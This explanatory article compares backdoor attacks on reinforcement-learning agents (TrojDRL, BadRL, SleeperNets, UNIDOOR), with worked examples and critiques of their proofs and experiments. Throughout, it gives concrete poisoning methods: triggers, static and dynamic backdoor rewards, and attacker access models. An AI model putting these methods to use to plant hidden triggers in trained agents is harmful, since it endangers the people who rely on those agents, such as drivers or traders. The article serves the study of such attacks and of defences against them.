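# SleeperNets and UNIDOOR: how two backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents work and how they compare

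## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent?

In a backdoor attack on a reinforcement-learning agent, an attacker corrupts a small part of the experience the agent learns from during training. The trained agent does its job normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input, and then it takes an action the attacker picked in advance. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) showed this on Atari games, and later work extended it to simulated driving, robot navigation and trading. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) and *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) present attacks designed to work on many kinds of task, whereas earlier methods often failed outside the games they were tested on.

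### Learning to merge

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. In Highway Merge, a small driving task that Rathbun and colleagues use, the agent drives a car along a simulated highway. Another vehicle is about to come in from the side, and the car should move left to get out of its way. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, here a stack of four small greyscale images of the road, and responds with an *action*, such as changing lane to the left or right, or slowing down. The simulator then returns a *reward*, which is a number, and the next state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The state, action and reward of a single step make up a *transition*, which the agent stores to learn from.

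The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that usually gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1.

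In an invented example, the car receives a reward of 1 for every step without an accident and −10 for a crash, which ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. With three steps to go, moving left gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Moving right gives 1 now and a crash one step later, so 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the same sum when the agent begins with that action. Moving left has a Q-value of 2.71 here and moving right has one of −8, so a well-trained agent moves left.

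Researchers describe such a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which specifies the possible states and actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and γ. Two algorithms for finding a good policy come up often in research on backdoors. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gathers a batch of fresh experience, shifts the policy a limited distance towards the actions that turned out better than expected, and discards the batch. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q-value of every action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and trains on transitions from a large store of past experience called the replay buffer.

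### The trigger, the target action and the attacker's two aims

Both algorithms learn from recorded numbers, so anyone who can edit the record can change what the agent learns. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the policy by editing the record. Its *trigger* is a change to the agent's observation, and its *target action* is the action the attacker wants the agent to take whenever the trigger is present. In Rathbun and colleagues' attack on Highway Merge, the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard at the top of each image, and the target action is a move to the right, which causes a collision if the agent makes it at the wrong moment.

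To plant the rule, the attacker picks some training steps, adds the checkerboard to the state and replaces the true reward with a false one. This *backdoor reward* makes moving right look attractive when the checkerboard is there. *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes two ways to alter the states and rewards. The attacker can interfere while the agent interacts with its environment, or rewrite the transitions that the agent has already stored. The *poisoning budget* is the largest share of training steps that the attacker may alter. It is usually small, and Rathbun and colleagues allow 0.5% for Highway Merge and 0.03% for the Atari game Breakout.

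After training, the attacker only has to make the trigger appear in what the agent observes. Some triggers, such as a patch of pixels, take effect in the step where they appear. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, calls these instant triggers and distinguishes them from sequential triggers, which spread a pattern over several steps, such as a particular series of four moves.

Rathbun and colleagues express the attacker's two aims as formulas. Let π be the policy of an honestly trained agent and π⁺ that of the poisoned one. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and let a⁺ be the target action. *Attack success* means making π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), the probability of the target action in a triggered state, as high as possible on average. *Attack stealth* means making |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)| as small as possible on average, where V(π, s) is the value of policy π at state s in the unpoisoned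 task. An owner who tests the car on roads without the trigger then sees it drive normally. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) uses the same criterion and compares the poisoned policy with a clean one from the same learning algorithm.

These aims conflict because a single network has to learn both to drive and to take the target action when the trigger appears. Raising the backdoor reward makes the agent learn the target action more reliably, but its ordinary driving tends to get worse.

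The *attack success rate* (ASR) is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues record a clean episode, add the trigger to every observation in it and calculate the probability that the agent picks the target action. An exact match is too strict for a continuous action such as a steering angle, so *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) counts a success when every component of the action falls within a set distance of the target.

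*Benign performance* is how well the agent does its real task without the trigger, and the two papers measure it differently. SleeperNets reports a benign return ratio (BRR), which is the poisoned agent's return divided by that of an unpoisoned agent. UNIDOOR reports benign task performance (BTP), which places the agent's average reward on a scale between a lower and an upper bound for the task. For CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the bounds are 0 and 475. A BRR of 90% is therefore not equivalent to a BTP of 0.9.

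Neither ASR nor BTP is enough on its own to judge an attack. A car that always moves right has an ASR of 1 but is useless. Ma and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of ASR and BTP, which is high only when both are high. For example, an ASR of 1 and a BTP of 0.1 give a harmonic mean of only 0.18.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is also a change to the input that makes a model misbehave, and the result may look the same to a bystander. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't depend on tampering with the training. The attacker studies or probes the finished model and computes a disturbance that fools it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes.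 It classifies such attacks as "evasion" and lists "backdoor poisoning" separately.

A backdoor attacker creates the weakness, and so can tie it to almost any pattern. According to Rathbun and colleagues, this avoids several problems with adversarial examples: they take heavy computation at the moment of use, a disturbance that works on one observation often fails on the next, and many are so precise that the attacker needs direct access to the agent's sensors. A fixed trigger does not have to be recomputed for each observation, but the attacker needs access to the training, which evasion does not require.

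Kiourti and colleagues define a backdoor in a way that separates it from an adversarial example: an honestly trained agent should perform about equally well with the trigger and without it. Otherwise the trigger would be exploiting a sensitivity that the agent already had. In one of the tasks used by Rathbun and colleagues, the agent trades Bitcoin, and the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price. Their trigger is a separate on-off signal added to the observation. If they had changed the opening price instead, the bet might have been the right response to the false price, and the attack would have been closer to an adversarial example.

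Some poisoning attacks have no trigger. The attacker changes rewards or actions during training so that the agent learns a bad policy and follows it everywhere. Rathbun and colleagues call this policy replacement. It is harder to hide than a backdoor, because a backdoored agent behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

### One action or a whole behaviour

The backdoors described so far are *action-level*, meaning that one trigger causes one action. In a *policy-level* backdoor, a trigger causes a whole behaviour. Ma and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car. An action-level trigger makes the car turn sharply at a moment the attacker chooses, while a policy-level trigger makes it drive to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route. *BACKDOORL* (2021) is an early policy-level attack on agents that compete in two-player games. Certain moves by the opponent serve as the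 trigger, and the victim switches to a policy that loses quickly.

TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR are all action-level attacks. Ma and colleagues prefer this type because it is precise and lets an attacker change plans without retraining anything. For example, repeated triggers can steer the car to a supermarket as well as to a hospital. However, the attacker must keep inserting triggers into the agent's observations throughout the diversion, whereas a policy-level backdoor can keep running after a single signal.

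Policy-level attacks do not always require control over the training, although Ma and colleagues hold that they do and that action-level attacks do not. BAFFLE, which Ma and colleagues class as policy-level, poisons a dataset before any training begins, according to Dai and colleagues, although it has to corrupt 10% of the data.

### TrojDRL: a fixed payment for obedience

Kiourti and colleagues presented TrojDRL as the first training-time attack of this kind on deep reinforcement learning, though a backdoor in a maze-walking agent dates from the same year. Their trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the game screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to the state and sets the reward to +1 if the action is the target action and −1 otherwise. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

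The −1 reward matters as much as the +1 because TrojDRL targets *actor-critic* algorithms, which strengthen an action according to its *advantage*, its Q-value minus the value of the state. If every action in a triggered state received +1, the state would have a high value and no action would have a higher advantage than the others. If instead half of the triggered steps have the target action and a reward of +1, and the other half have other actions and a reward of −1, the state's value is 0, ignoring later rewards. The target action then has an advantage of +1, and the others have an advantage of −1.

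Kiourti and colleagues describe two attackers. The *strong* attacker can change states, rewards and actions (changing actions is called action tampering). It sets the action to the target action in half of the poisoned steps and to a different one in the rest, which produces the mixture just described. Such an attacker might be a hostile outside company that the victim has hired to train the agent. The *weak* attacker, who might be the maker of a rigged simulator, can change only states and rewards, and must see which action the agent takes before setting the reward. Stealth matters more for this attacker because the victim runs the training and can watch it. Neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the shape of the networks. In the Atari tests, the poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

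A weak attacker depends on the agent trying the target action by itself. This happens often in an Atari game with few possible moves, but may hardly ever happen when the action is continuous, such as an exact steering angle. Ma and colleagues therefore regard action tampering as crucial for continuous tasks. Rathbun and colleagues reject it as unnecessary, easier to detect and liable to make the agent's policy more conservative. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rathbun and colleagues tested their attack only on tasks with a limited set of actions. When a task was naturally continuous, they divided the range into discrete choices.

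### BadRL: poisoning where it hurts

TrojDRL poisons evenly spaced steps, and at many of them the target action does no harm. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Breakout, where a paddle has to catch a ball. Suppose the paddle should move right, but the target action is to stay still. Losing that step loses the game if the ball is close, but the agent can still catch the ball if it is far away.

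Cui and colleagues turn this into a number, the *attack value* of a state:

attack value = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

Q* is the Q-value under the best possible policy. In the driving example, when the other vehicle is about to enter, the attack value of moving right is 2.71 − (−8) = 10.71. On an empty road, both moves would bring 2.71 and the attack value would be 0. The attacker considers only states where a particular action is best, keeps a running list of their attack values, and poisons a new state only if its value ranks within a set top percentage of that list. Poisoning stops when the budget runs out. In four Atari games, poisoning 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps was enough for Cui and colleagues. This selectiveness can make the attack fail where dangerous states are rare. Rathbun and colleagues found that on Highway Merge, BadRL poisoned too rarely for the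 agent to learn the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues also use fixed rewards, but replace TrojDRL's reward of 1 with the smallest positive reward that the task gives, so that the false rewards stand out less. The agent gets this reward for the target action and its negative for any other action.

BadRL can also optimise the trigger. Each training step changes the network's weights in a direction called the gradient, and thousands of steps without the trigger may erase a backdoor that is rarely trained. Cui and colleagues adjust the trigger's position and colours so that the gradients from triggered states have as much as possible in common, measured by *mutual information*, with the gradients from the same states without the trigger. Training without the trigger then helps to preserve the backdoor. A simpler version, BadRL-M, skips this step and uses a manual trigger.

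This attack requires more access than TrojDRL. To estimate Q*, the attacker must first train a Q-network on the victim's task, which requires a simulator they can run for as long as necessary. Cui and colleagues nevertheless call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm or the underlying MDP. Rathbun and colleagues object that training the Q-network requires full access to the victim's task, which an attacker is unlikely to have when the task is proprietary, and that optimising the trigger also requires the gradients of the victim's policy network. Their description is more accurate, since anybody can run Breakout but an outsider would struggle to get access to a trading firm's simulator. Cui and colleagues suggest that an attacker could collect driving data with a private fleet in similar areas, which may be feasible but would be expensive.

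| Attack | Alters states and rewards | Alters actions | Simulator of the task | Gradients of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TrojDRL, weak | Yes | No | No | No |
| BadRL, strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BadRL, weak | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| BadRL-M, manual trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some earlier attacks fix the backdoor reward before training starts, but an amount that suits one task may be too weak or too disruptive in another. SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) instead waits until an episode ends and computes the reward from what happened in it. It does not change the agent's actions or require the attacker to have their own simulator. UNIDOOR (Ma et al.) searches for a workable reward during training, guided by the agent's benign performance and attack success rate so far, and it also overwrites actions. Both papers call their attacks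 universal, meaning that the method carries over from task to task, although each backdoor still has its own trigger and target action.

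## Why do fixed backdoor rewards fail?

TrojDRL and BadRL both use *static reward poisoning*. The attacker chooses a number c before training starts. At every poisoned step, the agent receives c if it takes the target action and −c if it does anything else. Rathbun and colleagues prove that every choice of c fails on some task. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found no single value that worked on all the tasks they tried.

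### What the reward has to outweigh

The backdoor reward replaces only the reward of the poisoned step. The agent also takes later rewards into account, and the attacker leaves most of those unchanged.

In the driving example, γ is 0.9 and there are three steps to go. Moving left leads to two more rewards of 1, which are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 when the agent chooses. Moving right leads to a crash on the next step, which is worth −9. If the attacker poisons this step with c = 1, moving right is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and moving left is worth −1 + 1.71 = 0.71, so a well-trained agent still moves left. The later rewards make moving left worth 10.71 more than moving right, and the backdoor reward offsets only 2c of that difference, so the attack needs c to be above 5.355.

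More generally, the target action is the best choice in a triggered state only if

2c > γ × (value of the state after the best other action − value of the state after the target action)

The right-hand side changes from state to state. On an empty road it is 0, because both moves lead to equally good positions, so any positive c is enough. It tends to be largest where the target action does the most harm, and BadRL targets those states. BadRL uses the task's smallest positive reward as c, so c is very small in the states where it needs to be large. The attack can still succeed, because a neural network generalises and may apply a rule learned in easy states to hard ones, but the small c makes success harder.

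### A task where later rewards win

Rathbun and colleagues construct a very small MDP to show that no value of c guarantees a successful attack. The agent begins in a state named Start. If the attacker adds the trigger there, the target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action, a₁, earns −c but leads to a state named Survive, where the agent earns c at every subsequent step.

With γ = 0.9, the rewards in Survive are worth 0.9c + 0.81c + 0.729c + … = 9c. After subtracting the initial penalty, a₁ is worth 8c and the target action is worth c, so an agent that maximises its reward will ignore the trigger.

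The appendix to the SleeperNets paper gives a slightly different threshold, γ = 1/2, because it leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted, which makes a₁ worth 9c. That reward arrives one step after the choice, so by the usual definition it should be multiplied by γ, as it is in the appendix's other example. With that correction, a₁ is worth more when γ/(1 − γ) > 2, or γ > 2/3. The conclusion still holds, because the proof needs only some discount factor at which the attack fails.

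The sum also assumes that the task is tailored to the attacker's c. The attacker poisons only a share β of the steps, so the agent can collect c at every step in Survive only if the task itself gives a reward of c on the rest. If the task gave no reward for surviving, the agent would receive an average of βc per step there, and a₁ would be the better choice only when γ exceeded 2/(2 + β), which is about 0.9975 for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Above this threshold, raising c would still be useless, because it would increase the later rewards in the same proportion.

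*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) uses a similar task whose rewards do not depend on c. One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. If we ignore any later poisoned steps, the attacker needs c > γ/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. This threshold is 4.5 when γ is 0.9, 49.5 when it is 0.99 and 499.5 when it is 0.999. For any given γ below 1, some c is large enough, but the threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no fixed c works for every γ.

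### A task where a detour pays

A backdoor can also work but still damage the agent's normal behaviour. In the second MDP from Rathbun and colleagues, two paths lead from Start to a finish with reward c: a fast path through one intermediate state and a slow path through two. An unpoisoned agent takes the fast path because it reaches the reward sooner.

Now suppose the agent has learned the backdoor, so that it takes the target action and receives c whenever it sees the trigger. Each state along the way then works like a lottery ticket that pays c with probability β, and the slow path has one more ticket:

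fast path = γβc + γ²c

slow path = γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The extra ticket adds γ²βc to the discounted return, and the extra delay reduces it by γ²(1 − γ)c, so the slow path is better when β > 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Poisoning rate | Fast path | Slow path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980c | 0.970c | Fast |
| 0.5% | 0.985c | 0.980c | Fast |
| 5% | 1.030c | 1.069c | Slow |

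At a poisoning rate of 5%, the agent learns to take the slow path even when no trigger is present, so the attack is not stealthy. At 0.5%, this problem disappears. Rathbun and colleagues allow at most 0.5% in their main experiments, and at that rate γ would have to exceed 0.995 for the slow path to give a higher return. For Breakout, where they allow 0.03%, γ would have to exceed 0.9997.

These thresholds hold only if the backdoor reward equals the prize at the finish. If the prize is R, the slow path gives the higher return when βc > (1 − γ)R. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a discount factor of 0.99, this happens when c is more than twice R. An attacker who raises c to outweigh later rewards may therefore teach the agent to take detours.

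### Thirty-eight backdoors on six tasks

Ma and colleagues looked for the same difficulty in ordinary training runs. They varied TrojDRL's fixed reward and tested the attack on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of practice problems. The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, Lunar Lander, MountainCar, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker. They designed 38 backdoors for these tasks, 21 with a single trigger and 17 with several triggers in the same agent. Each trigger overwrites a number in the state. In one CartPole design, the trigger sets the cart's position to −4.8, and the target action is a push to the right. In a Lunar Lander design, the trigger sets the craft's angle to 3.14, and the target action fires the main engine.

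The score for each combination was the harmonic mean of benign performance and attack success rate. Scores varied widely with the reward, some attacks failed outright, and no fixed reward suited every task and design. Raising the reward generally made the backdoor more effective but worsened performance on the real task.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons why fixed rewards fail. Reward scales differ between tasks, so a reward of 1 may be huge in one and trivial in another. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a reward that suits it early on may not suit it later. In addition, linking a trigger to an action is usually much simpler than balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and a strong backdoor reward can make the simpler task dominate training. The two-path MDP assumes an agent that calculates perfectly, so it omits these problems, and a large c can do harm in more ways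 in real training than in that example.

The paper's main experiments show the trade-off. They include TrojDRL's reward of ±1 and a rule named TW, which adds 10 to the normal reward when the agent takes the target action and otherwise leaves it unchanged. TW shows the effect of a much larger bonus, although it isn't strictly static poisoning because the normal reward remains part of the total. The table gives averages for agents with a single backdoor.

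| Task | Benign performance, ±1 | ASR, ±1 | Benign performance, +10 | ASR, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| Acrobot | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.992 | 0.410 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| MountainCar | 0.826 | 0.810 | 0.497 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum | 1.000 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.972 | 0.883 | 0.508 | 0.998 |

The larger bonus raised the attack success rate on all six tasks. It did so without reducing benign performance on Acrobot and Pendulum, but it roughly halved benign performance on Bipedal Walker and cut it by about 40% on MountainCar. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot outside the Gym set, even ±1 was too large. The backdoor worked 99.5% of the time, but benign performance fell to 0.442.

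### Tuning the reward for each task

An attacker could respond by choosing a different c for each task, as Rathbun and colleagues did when they tested TrojDRL and BadRL. For each task, they picked a low value, the smallest at which the two attacks had some success, and a high value, the largest that was not supposed to damage benign performance much.

| Task | Low c | High c |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 | 0.1 |
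| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Breakout and Q*bert (Atari) | 1 | 5 |
| Car Racing | 5 | 10 |
| Highway Merge | 30 | 40 |

The highest value is 800 times the lowest, which supports Ma and colleagues' point about scale. Tuning c did not always make the attack work well, either. In Car Racing, raising c from 5 to 10 lifted the success rate of TrojDRL's weak version from 18.1% to 73.0%, but the agent's benign return fell from 96.2% of normal to 26.6%. On Highway Merge, raising c from 10 to 40 lifted the success rate from 4.3% to 57.2% and lowered the benign return from 98.2% to 90.4%. Raising it further to 50 brought no improvement.

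Each of these figures is an average of only three runs, and the runs differed a great deal. In Car Racing with c = 10, the standard deviation of the success rate was 46.7 percentage points. The trade-off that Ma and colleagues describe is a noisy tendency, and some results go against it. On Safety Car, doubling c improved both the success rate and the benign return of TrojDRL, and in Car Racing it lowered BadRL's success rate from 44.1% to 23.0%.

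### How much the proof and the experiments establish

The proof shows only that every fixed reward fails on some task. Such tasks may be rare, and an attacker who knows the task may still be able to find a c that works. TrojDRL's near-perfect success on Atari games is therefore consistent with the proof. At many steps in Breakout, a wrong move reduces later rewards only slightly, so a modest c can outweigh the loss.

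There is also theoretical support for fixed rewards. In Cui and colleagues' analysis, their attack, BadRL, is always viable, and it is stealthy under specific assumptions. Rathbun and colleagues write that earlier attacks with fixed rewards "lack any formal analysis or justification", which is unfair to BadRL. Both groups' theoretical results can still be right, since a guarantee may fail where its assumptions do not hold.

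The experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice, because Ma and colleagues used standard tasks that nobody had built to defeat the attack. But six small control problems are a narrow sample, and although no single reward value worked on all of them, each task might still have a value that works. Ma and colleagues object partly to the effort of finding that value, which takes expert knowledge and repeated trials, and an attacker may not get many attempts at somebody else's training run. The Highway Merge results suggest that some tasks may have no value that works, since none of the five that Rathbun and colleagues tried there made TrojDRL reliable.

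Backdoor rewards can also fail when the training program clips rewards to a narrow range, such as 0 to 1, as many do. Rathbun and colleagues show in their follow-up paper that SleeperNets, which computes its reward from the finished episode, then fails on their small task just as TrojDRL does. The target action can earn at most 1, while the other action is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 1/2 and reaches 9 when γ is 0.9. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training does not help, because the agent tries the action more often but earns no more from it. This does not refute Ma and colleagues' case for action tampering, which rests on how often the agent tries the action.

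## How does SleeperNets work?

SleeperNets sets the backdoor reward after an episode is over. The attacker uses the episode's record to work out how much reward the agent collected after a given step, and subtracts that amount from the step's reward. Later rewards then no longer affect which action is best in a triggered state, and the target action is the best choice there even if it leads to a crash. Rathbun and colleagues call this *dynamic reward poisoning*. They also change the reward of the preceding step, which is meant to keep the agent's normal behaviour intact.

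### Rewriting an episode after it ends

Each round of the attack has five steps:

1. The agent completes an episode of the normal task, with no trigger in its observations.
2. The attacker reads the whole record of states, actions and rewards, and picks a random share of the steps, within the poisoning budget.
3. At each chosen step, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded state and writes in a backdoor reward.
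4. The attacker adjusts the reward of the step just before it.
5. The agent learns from the altered record. PPO does so straight away, while DQN first puts the record in its replay buffer.

The attacker does not change the actions. In Highway Merge, the car might move left with no checkerboard in view, and the altered record would show that it moved left with the checkerboard in view and received a penalty. Because the agent never encounters the trigger while it drives, the trigger causes no crashes during training.

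The published algorithm rounds down the number of steps to poison. At a budget of 0.5%, a record of fewer than 200 steps would contain no poisoned steps, so the rule only makes sense for long episodes or for several episodes pooled together.

SleeperNets is an *outer-loop attack*. Training has an inner loop, in which the agent and the environment exchange actions, states and rewards, and an outer loop, in which the learning algorithm updates the policy from the collected experience. TrojDRL and BadRL work in the inner loop. Ma and colleagues describe the inner-loop attacker as a man in the middle who changes what the agent observes, may overwrite its action, and then changes the reward before it reaches the agent. This attacker sees each state just before the agent does and must decide at once whether to add the trigger. It doesn't yet know whether a crash or a safe merge will follow, so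 it cannot subtract the value of that outcome. At best, it can estimate the value with a Q-network trained in advance, as BadRL does.

The outer loop's access requirements are less clear. Rathbun and colleagues first wrote that it takes "the same level of adversarial access" as the inner loop, assuming that both attackers have broken into the machine that trains the agent. In the conference version, they keep that statement but add that the outer-loop attacker needs direct control over the victim's training process. They defend this as realistic by citing Verizon's 2024 count of 5,175 data breaches, but that figure covers breaches in general, so it is weak evidence of how often intruders reach a machine that trains agents. They also mention that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in their own agent without a break-in.

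*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a later paper from the same research group, distinguishes the two kinds of access. The maker of a rigged simulator can attack the inner loop, whereas an outer-loop attack often requires malware that can reach the training machine's memory. This later account is more convincing, because a simulator handles one step at a time and has no access to the stored record. An outer-loop attacker would need less access if the agent learned from a fixed dataset, since altering the dataset would be enough, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test this.

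Working from finished episodes also has a drawback, because the attacker depends on the agent's normal play for examples of the target action. If the agent has learned not to move right at a merge, its episodes contain few examples of moving right, and the attacker can mostly only penalize other actions. In an inner-loop attack, the agent sees the trigger and responds to it during the episode, so it takes the target action more often as it learns the backdoor. In their follow-up paper, Rathbun and colleagues give the speed at which agents settle on a policy as one reason Highway Merge is hard to poison.

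### The altered task

SleeperNets models the poisoned training as a second MDP, M′, built from the normal task M. M′ contains every normal state s and its triggered copy, δ(s). The agent moves through M′ as it would through M, except that at each step it lands in the triggered copy of the next state with probability β, the poisoning rate.

The rewards follow three rules. In the table, V is the value of the agent's current policy in M′, and 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise.

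| Current state | Next state | Reward in M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, s | Normal, s′ | R(s, a, s′) |
| Normal, s | Triggered, δ(s′) | R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′) |
| Triggered, δ(s) | Either kind | 1[a = a⁺] − γV(next state) |

When neither state has the trigger, the agent receives the task's own reward R.

In a triggered state, SleeperNets sets the reward to 1 for the target action or 0 for any other action, minus γV(next state). An agent judges an action by its reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the two value terms cancel and leave only the 1 or 0. Unlike with a fixed reward, the size of future rewards therefore doesn't affect which action the agent prefers.

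If the attacker did nothing else, that removal would distort the value of the preceding state. A triggered state is worth at most 1, whatever the normal state was worth, so the agent would expect to lose its future rewards with probability β at every step. This would be nearly the same as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − β), which would make the agent more short-sighted. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5%, a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth about 67 instead of 100.

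The reward for entering a triggered state prevents this by subtracting γ times the value of that state and adding γ times the value of the normal state that the trigger replaced. At the previous step, entering either state is then worth the same. This correction also removes the incentive for detours that fixed rewards can create.

### One altered step in numbers

Suppose γ is 0.9, the state that the attacker alters has a normal value of 5, and the next state has a value of 4. The discounted future is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the backdoor reward is:

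target action: 1 − 3.6 = −2.6

any other action: 0 − 3.6 = −3.6

Both numbers are penalties, but the agent still expects 3.6 from later steps, which brings the total to 1 for the target action and 0 for the other action. If the target action instead led to a disastrous state with a value of −10, the backdoor reward would be 1 + 9 = 10, and the total would again be 10 − 9 = 1.

Now take the step before, and suppose that it earned a reward of 1. Without the trigger, that step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Suppose also that the current policy takes the target action in the triggered state 20% of the time. The triggered state is then worth 0.2, and the preceding reward becomes:

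1 − 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.32

Adding the discounted value of the triggered state gives 5.32 + 0.18 = 5.5, as before. Once the agent always takes the target action, the triggered state is worth 1 (0.9 after discounting) and the preceding reward is 4.6, so the total is still 5.5.

### Two lemmas and two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues prove that these cancellations hold for every policy and use them to show that an optimal policy in M′ meets both of the attacker's aims.

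In M′, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there (Lemma 1). The future value cancels, so the target action has value 1 and every other action has value 0. Averaging these values over the policy's action probabilities gives the probability of the target action.

By Lemma 2, every policy has the same value in M′ as in M at every normal state. A state's value is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In M′, the next state has the trigger with probability β, but the correction makes it contribute as much to the value as the normal state it replaced. The values in M′ therefore obey the same equation as the values in M, and only one set of values can satisfy that equation. To see why, suppose two sets did, and let D be the largest difference between them at any normal state. D can be no larger than γ times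 an average of the differences at the next states, none of which exceeds D. So D ≤ γD, and because γ is below 1, D must be 0. Rathbun and colleagues make this argument using the eigenvalues of a transition matrix, and treat tasks of fixed length separately by working backwards from the last step.

By Theorem 1, a policy is optimal in the triggered states of M′ if and only if it always takes the target action there. This follows from Lemma 1, which shows that the value of a triggered state is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when the policy is certain to take the target action.

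*Theorem 2: a policy is optimal in the normal states of M′ if and only if it is optimal in M.* By Lemma 2, each policy has the same value in both tasks, so the ranking of policies is also the same.

The proofs rest on two assumptions about the trigger. Triggered states must never occur in the normal task, because the same state would otherwise have two conflicting reward rules. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to still work if such states are rare in the normal task. The trigger function must also be invertible, so that each triggered state comes from exactly one normal state. An extra on-off signal, as in the Bitcoin task, meets this condition. A patch that overwrites pixels may not meet it, since two images that differ only under the patch become identical. The patch still worked well in the experiments, and the attacker never has to recover the original image because the record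 already contains it.

The reward rules also require the exact value of the current policy at every state. The conclusion that training produces a backdoored agent holds only if the learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy.

### What "guaranteed in the limit" leaves open

Rathbun and colleagues say their guarantees hold "in the limit", which means for a learner that has found the best policy in M′. The theorems don't give a number of episodes or poisoned steps after which this will happen. They hold even when β is 0. In that case, the target action is still optimal in every triggered state, but the agent can't learn this because it never trains on a triggered state.

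On Highway Merge, with c at 40 and the future left in place, raising the poisoning budget from 0.1% to 0.25% raised the attack success rate from 1.1% to 95.1%. In the follow-up paper, agents train on this task for 100,000 steps. In a run of that length, the two budgets would allow 100 and 250 altered steps.

M′ also differs from an ordinary MDP in that its rewards depend on the agent's current policy, because the values that the attacker subtracts change whenever the policy does. The usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges assume fixed rewards, and Rathbun and colleagues do not give a proof for rewards that change. Their conclusion is still plausible, because under any policy the target action has a Q-value of 1 in a triggered state and every other action has a Q-value of 0. Each improvement of the policy therefore favors the target action in triggered states. In normal states, the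 Q-values match those of the unpoisoned task.

A replay buffer weakens this argument because it holds rewards that the attacker computed for older policies. Rathbun and colleagues encountered this problem in the follow-up paper when they used a different attack, Q-Incept, against DQN. They altered transitions when the agent drew them from the buffer instead of when it stored them. The main SleeperNets experiments all used PPO, which keeps no such buffer.

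Theorem 2 is also narrower than the definition of stealth, which does not require either agent to be optimal. If training stops early or the network cannot represent the best policy, the theorem does not limit how much the two agents may differ. It also does not cover a victim who clips rewards.

### Estimating the future from the record

The attacker does not know V. The practical attack estimates it by adding up the rewards that the agent went on to receive:

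V̂(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, until the end of the episode

This is a *Monte Carlo estimate*, which uses what followed a state in one episode to estimate what usually follows it. One lucky or unlucky episode can make the estimate far too high or too low, but the errors average out over many episodes. The estimate leaves out the chance that the next step is also poisoned, which happens about once in 200 steps at a poisoning budget of 0.5%.

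The backdoor reward then has two settings, α and c:

new rₜ = (c for the target action, −c for any other) − αγV̂(sₜ₊₁)

The constant c sets the gap in reward between the target action and the others. The practical attack gives the other actions −c instead of the 0 used in the theory, but this doesn't change which action is best. The weight α sets how much of the estimated future return the attacker subtracts from the poisoned step's reward. At α = 1, the attacker subtracts the whole estimate. At α = 0, the poisoned step's reward is ±c, as in TrojDRL, although the attacker still adjusts the previous step's reward.

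With exact values, c must exceed 1 − α times the threshold for a fixed reward. In the driving example with a crash ahead, α = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 5.355 to about 2.68. At α = 1, any positive c is enough.

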